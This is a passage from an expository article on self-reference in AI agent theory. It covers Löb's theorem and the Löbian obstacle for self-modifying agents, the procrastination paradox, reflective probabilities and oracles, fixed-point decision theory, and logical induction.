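Let φ be "391 is prime". T refutes this by multiplying 17 by 23. If T also proved "if T proves that 391 is prime, then 391 is prime", then by Löb's theorem it would prove that 391 is prime, making it inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it cannot prove this claim about its own reliability, even though it proves that 391 is composite. It can prove "if T proves that 391 is composite, then 391 is composite", but only because it proves outright that 391 is composite. The same argument with "0 = 1" in place of φ gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem,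 which states that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency.

### Why the agent cannot approve its own copy

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-modification in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a draft that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute released in 2013. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, by Fallenstein and Soares, describes the clearest setting for the problem. Their agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that nobody fully trusts. This component may suggest another action, along with a proof in T that the action has at least as much expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid, or the default if it isn't.

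Anyone who believes T's theorems can see that this agent does at least as well as its default. Now suppose the suggested action is to build a successor of the same design, with a better suggester and an equally good default. The agent needs a proof in T that the successor will do at least as well as its own default, and the natural argument is the one its designers used:

1. The successor's code shows that it will either take its default or take an action that T proves to be at least as good.
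2. If it takes the default, it does as well as the default.
3. If it takes another action, T proves that this action is at least as good as the default.
4. So the action is at least as good as the default.

To get from step 3 to step 4, the agent needs the statement "if T proves that this action is at least as good as the default, then it is" for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves this statement only for actions that T already proves to be at least as good. If T proved it for every action, T would also prove that the successor can do nothing worse than its default, which would make the default the worst possible choice. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, arises even if the successor is an exact copy of the agent.

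The agent could skip step 4 if it worked out beforehand what the successor would do in every situation and proved each action good separately. But a successor that receives 30 yes-or-no observations could meet over a billion different sequences. More importantly, an agent that can predict all of its successor's choices gains little from building it, just as someone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player would already play as well as that player. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require the agent to approve a successor from general facts about how it chooses, without knowing what it will choose. In their *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, Soares and Fallenstein call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

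Fallenstein and Soares point out that the Gödel machine has the same problem. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, but the machine cannot prove this, so it cannot use the four-step argument to approve a successor with the same axioms. It also cannot easily prove that a rewrite is better than staying as it is. If the axioms were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could prove anything, and it might by luck find a proof in favor of the best possible plan and adopt it. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that the rewrite is strictly better.

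His example of the faster searcher now looks harder to justify. A faster searcher would find proofs that the old one would never have had time to reach, so the machine has to show that rewrites based on those proofs would be good. It cannot rely on the obvious argument, that its successor's proofs can be trusted. Some special argument might still work, and nobody has shown that a Gödel machine never rewrites itself.

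### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares show what would follow from adding the missing principle to T, using an agent that wants someone to press a button and does not care when. At each step the agent can press the button or wait. Waiting leaves its code and situation unchanged. Pressing is the default and is worth 1. Waiting is worth whatever the agent's choice at the next step is worth.

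Suppose T contains a reflection principle for itself. The agent can then reason as follows:

1. If I wait, my successor will either press the button or wait.
2. If it presses, waiting now is worth 1.
3. If it waits, it will have a proof in T that waiting is worth at least as much as pressing, which is 1.
4. Whatever T proves is true, so in this case too waiting is worth at least 1.
5. Waiting is therefore at least as good as pressing.

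The agent accepts the proof and waits. At the next step it is in the same position and waits again, so it never presses the button. The equation for the value of waiting does not reveal the mistake. If the agent always waits, the equation only sets the value of waiting equal to itself, which is true whether that value is 1 or 0.

Löb's theorem makes any theory with a reflection principle for itself inconsistent, so it is hardly surprising that such a theory leads to bad decisions. Fallenstein and Soares make the more worrying point that the informal argument requires only that the agent trust its later reasoning enough, whatever theory it uses. A person who always plans to do a job tomorrow makes much the same mistake. Christiano and colleagues tried to avoid the Löbian obstacle with a system that assigns probabilities to sentences instead of proving them, but the paradox arises there in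 almost the same form.

An agent that uses only ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, has no reflection principle, so it cannot take step 4. It finds no proof that waiting is good enough and presses the button by default. Lacking a reflection principle therefore keeps the agent from procrastinating, but also from approving a good successor. Any method that removes this obstacle must also avoid the paradox.

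Löb's theorem can also help agents. In the other paper that MIRI announced with the tiling draft, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues use the logic of provability to let programs cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. In a simple version, each of two identical programs can read the other's code and cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Let C be "both cooperate", and ignore limits on the length of the search. If C has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, so T proves □C → C from their code alone. By Löb's theorem, T proves C, and each program gets 2 instead of the 1 it would get if both defected. Here the proof leads the programs to do what it predicts, whereas a proof that somebody will press the button later removes the agent's reason to press.

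### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered changing the agent's standard for acting so that an action is permissible if it is safe or if T proves that it is permissible. This standard fails, although it appears to let the agent rely on a successor's proofs, since a chain of such proofs ought to end in a proof of safety. For any action, the definition itself gives T a proof of "if T proves this action permissible, then it is permissible". By Löb's theorem, T then proves that every action is permissible, including the disastrous ones.

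A safer method gives each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each theory Tₙ₊₁ consist of Tₙ and a reflection principle for Tₙ. None of these theories has a reflection principle for itself, and all are consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a kind of very large infinite set. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and cannot approve another successor in this way. In the button example, it could wait seven times but would then have to press the button.

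Starting with a stronger theory doesn't let an agent keep rewriting itself indefinitely. An agent could begin with a theory that has reflection principles for all the Tₙ, but its first successor would have to use one particular Tₙ and would have only n rewrites left. More elaborate infinite series of theories run out too, because any descending series of ordinals, the numbers that extend counting into the infinite, ends after finitely many steps.

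Each successor can also prove less than the agent that built it. For example, the bottom theory might be Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard theory of the whole numbers. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped hydra, which grows new ones after each cut, and the player always wins eventually. For each particular height, PA proves that the player beats every hydra of that height, but it does not prove that the player beats all hydras. PA with a reflection principle for PA does prove this, because PA proves that such a proof exists for each height. An agent that moves down to PA therefore can no longer prove that the player beats all hydras, although its predecessor could.

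To allow an endless series of rewrites, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff reversed the order, so that T₀ has a reflection principle for T₁, T₁ has one for T₂, and so on. The simplest version fails because the theories all have the same form, so raising every index by one turns any proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. T₀ can prove this, which gives it a reflection principle for itself and makes it inconsistent.

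They repaired the series by adding a condition to each principle. Tₙ now includes the principle that Tₙ₊₁ proves only truths, provided that n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a slightly smaller version of set theory. With PA as the underlying theory, an agent can check this condition for any particular n by inspecting the number. It cannot prove the condition for all n, since that would amount to proving ZF consistent, so it cannot raise all the indices at once. If ZF is consistent, the condition never fails, and the rewrites can continue forever. But T₀ also proves that the condition fails for some n, because otherwise T₀ would have a reflection principle for itself. An agent that uses T₀ would therefore be certain that ZF is inconsistent, which is a strange belief to require of a well-designed agent.

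Fallenstein found an infinite series of theories without this defect, each of which proves only truths. Its reflection principles cover only statements of the form "at every time t, such-and-such holds", where a finite computation can check each case. "The agent has not destroyed the world by time t" can have this form if the environment is computable. "The button gets pressed eventually" does not, because no finite wait can refute it, so the restriction excludes the goal that caused the paradox.

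Some comparisons of expected utility also fit the restricted form. Suppose each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the utilities of successive steps by 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. After steps 0 to 10, the remaining steps can add at most about 0.001. An action is then at least as good as the default exactly when, for every pair of times, the default's total up to the first time is no greater than the action's total up to the second plus the most the action could still yield after that. Checking each pair takes a finite calculation if the utilities are computable fractions. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) adapts a related proof to diagrams of cause and effect with a particular structure.

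Another of Fallenstein's ideas, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff develop, lets the agent and its successors all use the same theory. The theory contains a number κ, whose value it leaves almost entirely unspecified. It has an axiom that if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves φ, then φ is true with κ replaced by κ − 1. When a successor proves an action safe for κ steps, its predecessor can conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. The theory is consistent because we can interpret κ as 0, in which case the axiom has no effect. If κ can be interpreted as n, it can also be interpreted as n + 1, so it can be as large as we like. From outside the theory, we can therefore see that there is no limit to the number of safe steps. But it is unclear what value an agent using this theory would think κ has.

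These constructions show that Löb's theorem does not rule out an endless series of successors that all act on proofs. They are less convincing as descriptions of what a rational agent should believe. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extended their formalism to deterministic environments that the agent only partly knows, but had only a very crude version for probabilistic ones. They left open what basic rule a self-modifying agent should use when outcomes are uncertain.

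### Giving up knowledge of one's own knowledge

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, looks for the fault in the standard logics of knowledge and belief. Löb's proof works for knowledge as well as for provability if the agent can form sentences about its own knowledge, draws the consequences of what it knows, knows every theorem, and knows that it knows whatever it knows (positive introspection). Most logics of knowledge also have a truth axiom, which says that whatever the agent knows is true. Together with Löb's theorem, this axiom implies that the agent knows every sentence, including contradictions. In logics of belief, an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction is enough to imply that it believes every sentence.

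Ahrenbach finds that four well-known systems fail once they allow self-reference:

| Logic | What it describes | Where positive introspection comes from |
|---|---|---|
| S5 | knowledge | follows from truth and from knowing what one does not know |
| S4, in Hintikka's version | knowledge | is an axiom |
| KD45 | belief | is an axiom |
| Kraus and Lehmann's system | knowledge and belief | follows from other axioms |

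He then proposes two logics that he calls Löb-safe. Both drop positive introspection (Axiom 4) but still require that whatever an agent knows is true and that its beliefs are consistent. Neither assumes that an agent who lacks some knowledge or belief always knows or believes that it lacks it, since such assumptions can bring positive introspection back. In the stronger logic, an agent that believes a statement cannot also believe that it doesn't know the statement. The weaker logic only rules out the agent knowing that it doesn't know the statement.

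Ahrenbach considers giving up the truth axiom instead. The agent would then be what the logician Raymond Smullyan called modest, meaning it would be confident in particular beliefs for which it has good reasons, but not in its beliefs generally. Ahrenbach does not pursue this because it would contradict the long-held view that nobody can know a falsehood.

If a self-modifying agent knows that whatever it knows is true, it can approve a successor that acts only on knowledge. But this truth axiom can lead to a contradiction, even without positive introspection. Let D be the sentence "the agent does not know D". If the agent knew D, then D would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know D. This proves D, and in both logics the agent knows every theorem, so it does know D. Philosophers call this contradiction the knower paradox. The argument does not apply to Ahrenbach's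 belief operator, because a belief can be false, but it makes his knowledge operator inconsistent if the language contains sentences such as D.

An agent whose knowledge consists of proofs in T must have positive introspection. This property corresponds to the third fact in the proof of Löb's theorem, which holds because T can check proofs. Ahrenbach's proposal may suit people, who often do not know what they know, better than it suits a machine that records every proof it finds.

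### Does the obstacle matter?

Some computer scientists think the problem is artificial. Engineers routinely prove useful facts about real programs, even though, by Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given nontrivial property. They can divide a program's possible states into a finite number of groups, draw an arrow from one group to another wherever a transition might be possible, and check the diagram exhaustively. A self-modifying agent could likewise restrict itself to rewrites that are easy to check. Critics add that people predict and change their own behaviour without running into Löb's theorem, so there is little reason to expect that a machine would run into it.

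Defenders of the research reply that the Löbian obstacle is separate from undecidability. Rice's theorem still allows proofs about easy cases, whereas the Löbian obstacle blocks one of the easiest, an agent approving an exact copy of itself. Program analysis establishes what a given program will do, for example that a counter falls by one on each pass through a loop until the loop ends. An agent at the start of a long series of rewrites would instead need to show that a program will reason correctly about programs it has yet to design, which will design others in turn. The agent would have no code to analyse for the later programs.

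They also doubt that informal reasoning could be reliable enough for such a series. If each rewrite independently had a one-in-a-million chance of going badly wrong, an agent would have a 37% chance of getting through a million rewrites. For a 99% chance of getting through a billion, the risk of each would have to be about one in a hundred billion. Human judgement is nowhere near that reliable, and people often fail even to predict how they will act in a different mood. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky prefers proofs because the risk of failure then need not add up independently with each rewrite, since all the proofs are good if the theory proves only truths.

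This is a strong argument for some kind of proof, but not every risk is shared across rewrites. A hardware fault in the proof checker could occur at any rewrite, and a proof about a model of the world is only as good as the model. Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for describing the physical environment, but they defend it as a natural tool for reasoning about source code. They expect self-improving systems to use it when they need very high confidence.

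The critics are right that the obstacle arises from a particular way of justifying a rewrite. According to Demski, Stuart Armstrong observed that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. An agent might also rely on tests instead of proofs, but tests give a weaker guarantee.

A commenter on Demski's post *seeking collaborators* would rather study systems with a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning algorithm that stays the same while the rest becomes very powerful. If the proof checker were in the fixed part, people could judge it once and the agent would never have to approve a new one. But the agent also could not replace the checker with a better one, and the Gödel machine's main attraction was that it could rewrite every part of itself.

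## Can an agent hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs?

An agent that judges rewrites by probability instead of proof needs to know something about its own probabilities. For instance, if it builds a successor that will act on the same beliefs, it has to know roughly what those beliefs are. Exact self-knowledge is impossible once the agent considers sentences whose truth depends on the probabilities it assigns, even though a program can read those probabilities from its own memory.

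### The probabilistic liar

Let G be the sentence "the agent's probability for this sentence is below one half". The diagonal lemma shows that such a sentence exists for any agent that can describe its own probabilities in a language with some arithmetic. Let P(G) be the probability the agent assigns to G, and suppose the agent is always certain of its exact probabilities.

- If P(G) is below 1/2, the agent is certain that it is below 1/2. The agent is then certain of G, so P(G) is 1.
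- If P(G) is 1/2 or more, the agent is certain that it is not below 1/2. The agent is then certain that G is false, so P(G) is 0.

Both cases contradict themselves, so no value works.

The logician Alfred Tarski used a similar sentence, "this sentence is not true", to show that an expressive language cannot contain a predicate for its own truth. Logicians have usually responded either by building a hierarchy of languages, each of which can describe truth only in the languages below it, or by leaving some sentences neither true nor false. Neither response suits an agent that reasons about itself, because no single language in the hierarchy covers all of the agent's beliefs, and the sentences without a truth value include many useful ones about self-reference as well as the paradoxes.

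### Self-knowledge with a margin

In 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász proposed giving up exactness instead. According to MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), they showed that a language that cannot contain its own truth predicate can still contain its own probability function.

They require the agent's probabilities to be coherent. A model of a theory is an interpretation of its language that makes all the axioms true and settles the truth of every other sentence. Probabilities are coherent if there is some way to weight the models so that P(φ) is always the total weight of the models in which φ is true. Their reflection principle then covers every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

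if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

The P outside the inner brackets is the probability the agent assigns. The P applied to the quoted sentence is a symbol in the agent's language. The principle makes the agent certain that its probability lies in each open interval (one without its endpoints) that contains it. If the probability is 1/2, the principle does not make the agent certain that it is exactly 1/2, or at least 1/2.

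G no longer causes a contradiction. If P(G) were above 1/2, the agent would be certain of that, and so certain that G is false, which would make P(G) 0. If P(G) were below 1/2, the agent would be certain of G, which would make P(G) 1. P(G) must therefore be 1/2, and the earlier argument doesn't rule this out. The agent is certain that P(G) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.4999 and 0.5001, and so on, but it doesn't know whether P(G) is below 1/2. Since G is true exactly when P(G) is below 1/2, the agent gives that possibility a probability of 1/2. The *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* shows that the same argument works for thresholds in general, so a threshold of 0.3 in the sentence gives a probability of 0.3.

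The case of G alone shows why such probabilities exist. Suppose the agent believes everything the principle would have it believe if its probability for G were x, and let y be a probability it could then give G. If x is below 1/2, y must be 1, and if x is above 1/2, y must be 0. If x is exactly 1/2, the agent knows only that its probability is very close to 1/2, so y can be anything from 0 to 1. On a graph of y against x, these points form a horizontal line at height 1, a vertical drop at x = 1/2 and a horizontal line at height 0. The drop crosses the diagonal y = x at 1/2, which is the fixed point. If the agent knew its probability exactly, the vertical drop would disappear and the graph would jump from 1 to 0 without meeting the diagonal.

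The full proof treats all sentences together. It maps each coherent assignment of probabilities to the set of coherent assignments that are certain of every open-interval statement true of the first one. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then shows that some assignment belongs to its own set. The intervals have to be open because the theorem requires, among other things, that membership be preserved under limits. If an assignment gives φ a value strictly between a and b, so does every assignment close enough to it. But a statement such as "P('φ') is exactly 1/2" can be true of one assignment and false of others arbitrarily close to it.

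### The price of the construction

Kakutani's theorem provides no method for finding the probabilities, and no program can compute them. Suppose a program could compute P to within 0.1. Kleene's recursion theorem would then let us write a program M that obtains its own code and estimates P("M outputs 1"). M outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. A theory with some arithmetic proves what M outputs, so coherent probabilities give "M outputs 1" the value 0 if M outputs 0 and the value 1 if M outputs 1. The estimate is therefore wrong by at least 1/2, which contradicts the assumption that it is within 0.1.

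The 2013 construction also assumes logical omniscience because, as *Inductive Coherence* (2016) points out, coherent probabilities don't allow uncertainty about the result of a computation. Logical inductors have computable probabilities, but they gain similar self-knowledge only gradually.

Another drawback is that the agent can doubt a general statement about whole numbers while being certain of every instance. For each n, it is certain that its probability for G is within 1/n of 1/2. If this held for all n together, the probability would be exactly 1/2 and G would be false, so the agent gives the general statement a probability of at most 1/2. It reasons as if there might be whole numbers larger than all of 1, 2, 3 and so on. Logicians call interpretations with such extra numbers non-standard models. The post *reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves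 that every coherent assignment that satisfies the principle gives all its probability to non-standard models. Such an agent could hold the combination of beliefs behind the procrastination paradox, being certain that someone will eventually press a button and also certain, for each ordinary step, that nobody presses it at that step.

### Löb's theorem without certainty

The margin also explains Armstrong's observation that the Löbian obstacle does not carry over to probabilities. Löb's proof relies on the fact that if T proves a sentence, T also proves that it proves that sentence. The probabilistic version replaces "T proves φ" with "P('φ') is at least 0.9". An agent whose probability for φ is exactly 0.9 can be certain that this probability is above any given number below 0.9, such as 0.8999, but not that it is at least 0.9. The proof fails for probabilities because it needs the same condition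 to hold at both levels.

Löb's theorem itself also fails for this agent. The agent is certain that 391 is composite, so by the reflection principle it is certain that its probability for "391 is prime" is below 0.9. It is therefore certain that "if my probability that 391 is prime is at least 0.9, then 391 is prime", because the "if" part is false. If Löb's theorem applied, the agent would have to be certain that 391 is prime, and it isn't. By contrast, a consistent theory T cannot prove "if T proves that 391 is prime, then 391 is prime".

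This removes an obstacle, but it doesn't give the agent general trust in its own beliefs. The agent accepts the statement about 391 because it knows that the probability is low. It hasn't learned that its high probabilities are reliable. It cannot even be certain of the reflection principle. If it were certain that its probabilities were coherent and satisfied the principle, it could work through the two cases for G and conclude that P(G) is exactly 1/2. G would then be false, so the agent would give it probability 0, although the principle requires 1/2.

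The agent also cannot treat the principle as merely possible. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that giving any positive probability to the principle holding and the agent being coherent leads to a contradiction. This ruled out a plan to start with a small probability and raise it by repeated conditioning. A weaker principle might still work.

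### An oracle that answers questions about itself

Two agents that predict each other can face the same kind of circularity. In Matching Pennies, each of two players chooses heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited time and access to each other's code. If each could predict the other perfectly, both would win, which is impossible. If each simulates the other, neither simulation finishes.

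Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, break the circle with an imaginary device that programs can consult. The oracle O takes a program M and a fraction p, and answers whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may itself consult O. For programs that always halt and output 0 or 1, O is reflective if it follows these rules:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O(M, p) = 1.
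- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, O(M, p) = 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, O may answer at random, with any odds.

Let M be the program that queries O(M, 0.5) and outputs the opposite of the answer. If O answers 1 with probability q, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is above 1/2, M outputs 1 with probability below 1/2, so O should always answer 0. If q is below 1/2, O should always answer 1. Only q = 1/2 is consistent, because M's probability of outputting 1 is then exactly at the threshold, where O may randomise. A program can estimate another program's probability of outputting 1 to any precision by querying O with different values of p, but it cannot detect exact equality because O's answers may be random there.

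The proof that a reflective oracle exists again uses a fixed point. It starts with any guess about how often the oracle answers 1 to each question and how often each program outputs 1. The rules turn the guessed program probabilities into new oracle probabilities, and advancing each program by one step turns the guesses into new program probabilities. For example, if a program's first step is a fair coin flip, its new probability is the average of the guesses for the two programs that could result. A guess that these operations can leave unchanged describes a reflective oracle, and an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem shows that such a guess exists. The freedom to randomise at the threshold serves the same purpose as the vertical drop in the graph for G.

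An agent with two actions needs to consult the oracle only once. Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, and scale the utilities to 1 and 0.75. The agent writes a program E that simulates both actions and outputs 1 with probability

(utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1) / 2.

In this example, E outputs 1 with probability 0.375. The agent asks the oracle whether that probability is greater than 1/2 and takes the answer as its action. The oracle returns 0, so the agent collects the $20. The simulated world may contain other agents that use the same method, because each of them makes one call to the oracle and halts.

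In Matching Pennies, these agents must each play heads half the time. If the second player favoured heads, the oracle would make the first always play heads, and the second would then always play tails. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. But many games have several equilibria. Two drivers who meet on a road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, and which they do depends on the reflective oracle. The agents' beliefs differ between the two outcomes but are accurate in both.

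No program can compute a reflective oracle, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves that a program can converge to one. The program tries partial oracles that answer more and more questions with increasing precision. It runs the programs those questions are about for longer and longer, and backtracks when an oracle's answers conflict with the results. Nobody can tell how close the current guess is. The agents in the theorems consult the finished oracle, which in effect gives them unlimited computing power, so they may learn from what they observe but never from thinking for longer.

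### Agents that predict their own actions

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build agents that predict their own behaviour together with everything else. Each hypothesis describes a whole "universe", including how the agent learns and acts. The agent updates its beliefs on its own actions just as it does on what it sees.

The agent chooses by predicting what it would see after each possible action, setting aside its prediction of which action it will take. These conditional predictions are undefined for any action the agent is certain not to take. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require the agent to assign a positive probability to every possible history, a condition they call a grain of uncertainty.

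Because the agent treats its actions as evidence, it can cooperate where causal decision theory recommends defection. Suppose the agent in the earlier prisoner's dilemma assigns probability 0.9 to a similar agent making the same choice. Cooperating then has an expected value of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8, and defecting has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. A prior that favours simple universes makes such expectations more likely, because two agents that share a program take less code to describe than two unrelated ones.

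These predictions become accurate if the agent's hypotheses include the universe it is in. This is hard because that universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on its hypotheses. Adding a hypothesis that describes its current behaviour changes what it does, and the new behaviour may not match any of its hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues solve this by extending reflective oracles and by proving that a "reflective universal inductor" exists. This is a predictor whose hypotheses can include universes containing programs that query the same predictor.

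*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to give consistent beliefs to Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that predicts its own policy separately from its environment. Self-AIXI looks for the best next action, assuming it will later act as predicted, instead of planning far ahead.

The guarantees cover only what the agent goes on to experience. The agent may stay wrong about actions it never takes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach equilibria in which each agent best responds to its own beliefs, but those beliefs can contain such errors.

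### Beliefs that help make themselves true

So far, the agent's beliefs have affected only sentences about those beliefs and programs that query them, but beliefs can also change ordinary events. Suppose an athlete's chance of clearing a bar depends on her confidence, and let f(p) be her actual chance when she believes her chance is p. Her belief is accurate when f(p) = p.

If an athlete who believes her chance of success is p has an actual chance of f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, her only accurate belief is 0.5. If she believes 0.9, her actual chance is 0.82. Correcting her belief to 0.82 lowers her chance to 0.756, and further corrections bring it closer to 0.5. Complete confidence would be inaccurate but would give her a chance of 0.9.

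Suppose an agent who assigns probability p to her own success will succeed with probability f(p), where f(p) is 0.9 when p exceeds 0.5 and 0.1 otherwise. Both 0.9 and 0.1 are then accurate beliefs, because each equals her chance of success if she holds it.

If the values are reversed, f(p) is 0.1 when p exceeds 0.5 and 0.9 otherwise. No belief is then accurate, because confidence makes her likely to fail and doubt makes her likely to succeed, as with the sentence G.

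Demski's *FixDT* (fixed-point decision theory) requires the agent to settle on a fixed point of f and, if there are several, to choose the one with the highest expected utility. The athlete with two accurate beliefs should therefore believe 0.9. To guarantee a fixed point, the agent's picture of f has to be continuous, with no jumps. Demski treats this as a limit on the agent's self-knowledge. In the reversed case, the athlete could replace the jump with a steep line from 0.9 at p = 0.49 to 0.1 at p = 0.51, which has a fixed point at 0.5. But if the real f still jumps, believing 0.5 gives her a chance of 0.9, so her belief is consistent with her own picture of f but not accurate.

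Choosing among several fixed points is a decision, even though the result is an accurate belief. If there is only one fixed point, the agent has nothing to decide. When 0.1 and 0.9 are both fixed points, evidence cannot favour either, because whichever belief the athlete adopts will be accurate, so only her preferences can settle the choice. This differs from wishful thinking because she may choose only beliefs that match her chance of success once she holds them. That rule stops the athlete with f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p from convincing herself that she can't fail. An agent that cared only about success would reject the rule. Demski defends it by arguing that numbers chosen for their good effects are no longer calibrated probabilities.

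On this view, even ordinary actions can be self-fulfilling beliefs. If an engineer wires a robot's motor to switch on whenever the robot expects it to, the robot moves by choosing what to expect. It doesn't need a separate list of actions, only accurate beliefs about which parts of the world respond to its expectations.

It is hard to see how the robot could learn those beliefs, because it observes outcomes but never f itself. Suppose the athlete with two accurate beliefs gives three quarters of her weight to the false hypothesis that her chance always lies halfway between her belief and 0.1, and the rest to the true f. The weighted average of the two has only one fixed point, 0.1. At that belief, both hypotheses predict success one time in ten, so her results will never count against the false one, and she will never discover that 0.9 would also have been accurate.

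Demski suggests that an agent may still be able to learn attractive fixed points, where a slightly wrong belief produces results closer to the fixed point than the belief was. A reviewer of *FixDT* sketched how this could work for an agent that controls one of two switches but doesn't know which. The other switch behaves like a fair coin. As the agent observes which switch matches its expectations, it becomes more confident that it controls that one. The reviewer saw no harm in limiting agents to attractive fixed points, but Demski worries that the attractive ones can be terrible while the unattractive ones are wonderful.

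His example is a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help to cause them. Each week there are about 5% more runs than the network forecast. A forecast of no runs would be accurate, but if the network forecasts 100 and then honestly corrects its figure every week, the number of runs will pass 160 in ten weeks. If the network published 10% less than the honest figure, the runs would dwindle, since 0.9 × 1.05 is less than 1, but only until viewers learned to add the 10% back.

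## What can be guaranteed about beliefs that are revised without end?

Correcting a forecast every week does not guarantee that it ever becomes accurate, as the bank runs show. Unlike those forecasts, most statements about numbers and programs stay true or false whatever anyone believes about them, but an agent that revises its beliefs badly can still be wrong about them forever. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent smaller than its world has to revise its beliefs in ways other than conditioning, and so loses many of the guarantees of Bayesian theory.

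*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) recovers some guarantees by revising the betting argument so that an agent no longer fails merely by losing to a bookmaker who has finished a calculation that the agent has not. The agent now fails only if a bookmaker with limited computing time could take unlimited money from it at limited risk. An algorithm whose probabilities pass this test is called a logical inductor.

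### Beliefs as prices

A deductive process is a program that outputs theorems in stages, called days. By day n it has output a finite set of sentences, Dₙ, and it never retracts any of them. For example, Dₙ might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

Each day the agent gives every sentence a price between $0 and $1, and it has to buy or sell shares in the sentence at that price. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 63 cents expresses a credence of 0.63.

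A trader is a program that places orders to buy or sell shares based on current and earlier prices. Its orders must vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny price change cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to write its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Traders hold many shares in sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues value these shares by considering every world that is plausible on a given day n. A plausible world labels each sentence true or false, follows the meanings of "and", "or" and "not", and makes everything in Dₙ true. 391 is prime in some plausible worlds until the deductive process rules it out. These worlds need not satisfy the rest of arithmetic, so supposing that 391 is prime does not make every other statement true.

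A trader exploits the prices if its net worth, across all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound. Prices meet the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits them.

### A trader that keeps winning

Suppose the agent prices "391 is composite" at 50 cents every day, and the deductive process publishes this sentence on day 4. A simple trader buys one share a day.

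| Day | Shares held | Total paid | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | $1.50 | −$1.50 | $1.50 |
| 4 | 4 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 5 | 5 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| 104 | 104 | $52.00 | $52.00 | $52.00 |

The trader never risks more than $1.50, and its gains have no limit if the price stays at 50 cents, so it exploits the prices. If the price instead halves its distance from $1 each day from day 5 onwards (75 cents, 87.5 cents and so on), the trader's later purchases gain it 25 cents, 12.5 cents, 6.25 cents and so on, which add up to only 50 cents. Its net worth then never passes $2.50, so it does not exploit these prices.

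But a bolder trader could buy one share on day 5, two on day 6, four on day 7 and so on, and gain 25 cents every day without risk, because the sentence has already been proved. The price of a proved sentence therefore has to approach $1 even faster than this.

### Setting prices that no efficient trader can exploit

It isn't obvious that any program can defend itself against every efficient trader at once. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one can by constructing it. Each day their algorithm does the following:

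1. List the traders. The algorithm works through all pairs of a program and a time limit, so that every efficient trader appears somewhere on the list. Only the first n traders take part on day n.
2. Cap their budgets. For each trader, the algorithm makes one version that can lose at most $1, another that can lose at most $2, and so on. Each version scales down any order that could take its losses past the cap in some plausible world.
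3. Combine their orders. The algorithm adds up the orders of all these versions, giving the version of trader k with a cap of b dollars the weight 1/2^(k+b). The weighted caps add up to $2, so the combined trader can never lose more than that.
4. Find prices at which the combined order can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world.

Suppose the last step involves one sentence and two traders. At a price of p dollars, the first trader orders 0.7 − p shares, where a negative number means a sale. The second orders (0.9 − p)/2 shares. The combined order is zero when p is about 0.77. At that price the first trader sells about 0.07 of a share and the second buys the same amount, so neither takes money from the agent. If the sentence turns out to be true, the second trader gains and can stake more in future without breaching its cap, while the first can stake less. Over time, prices depend more on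 traders that have been right.

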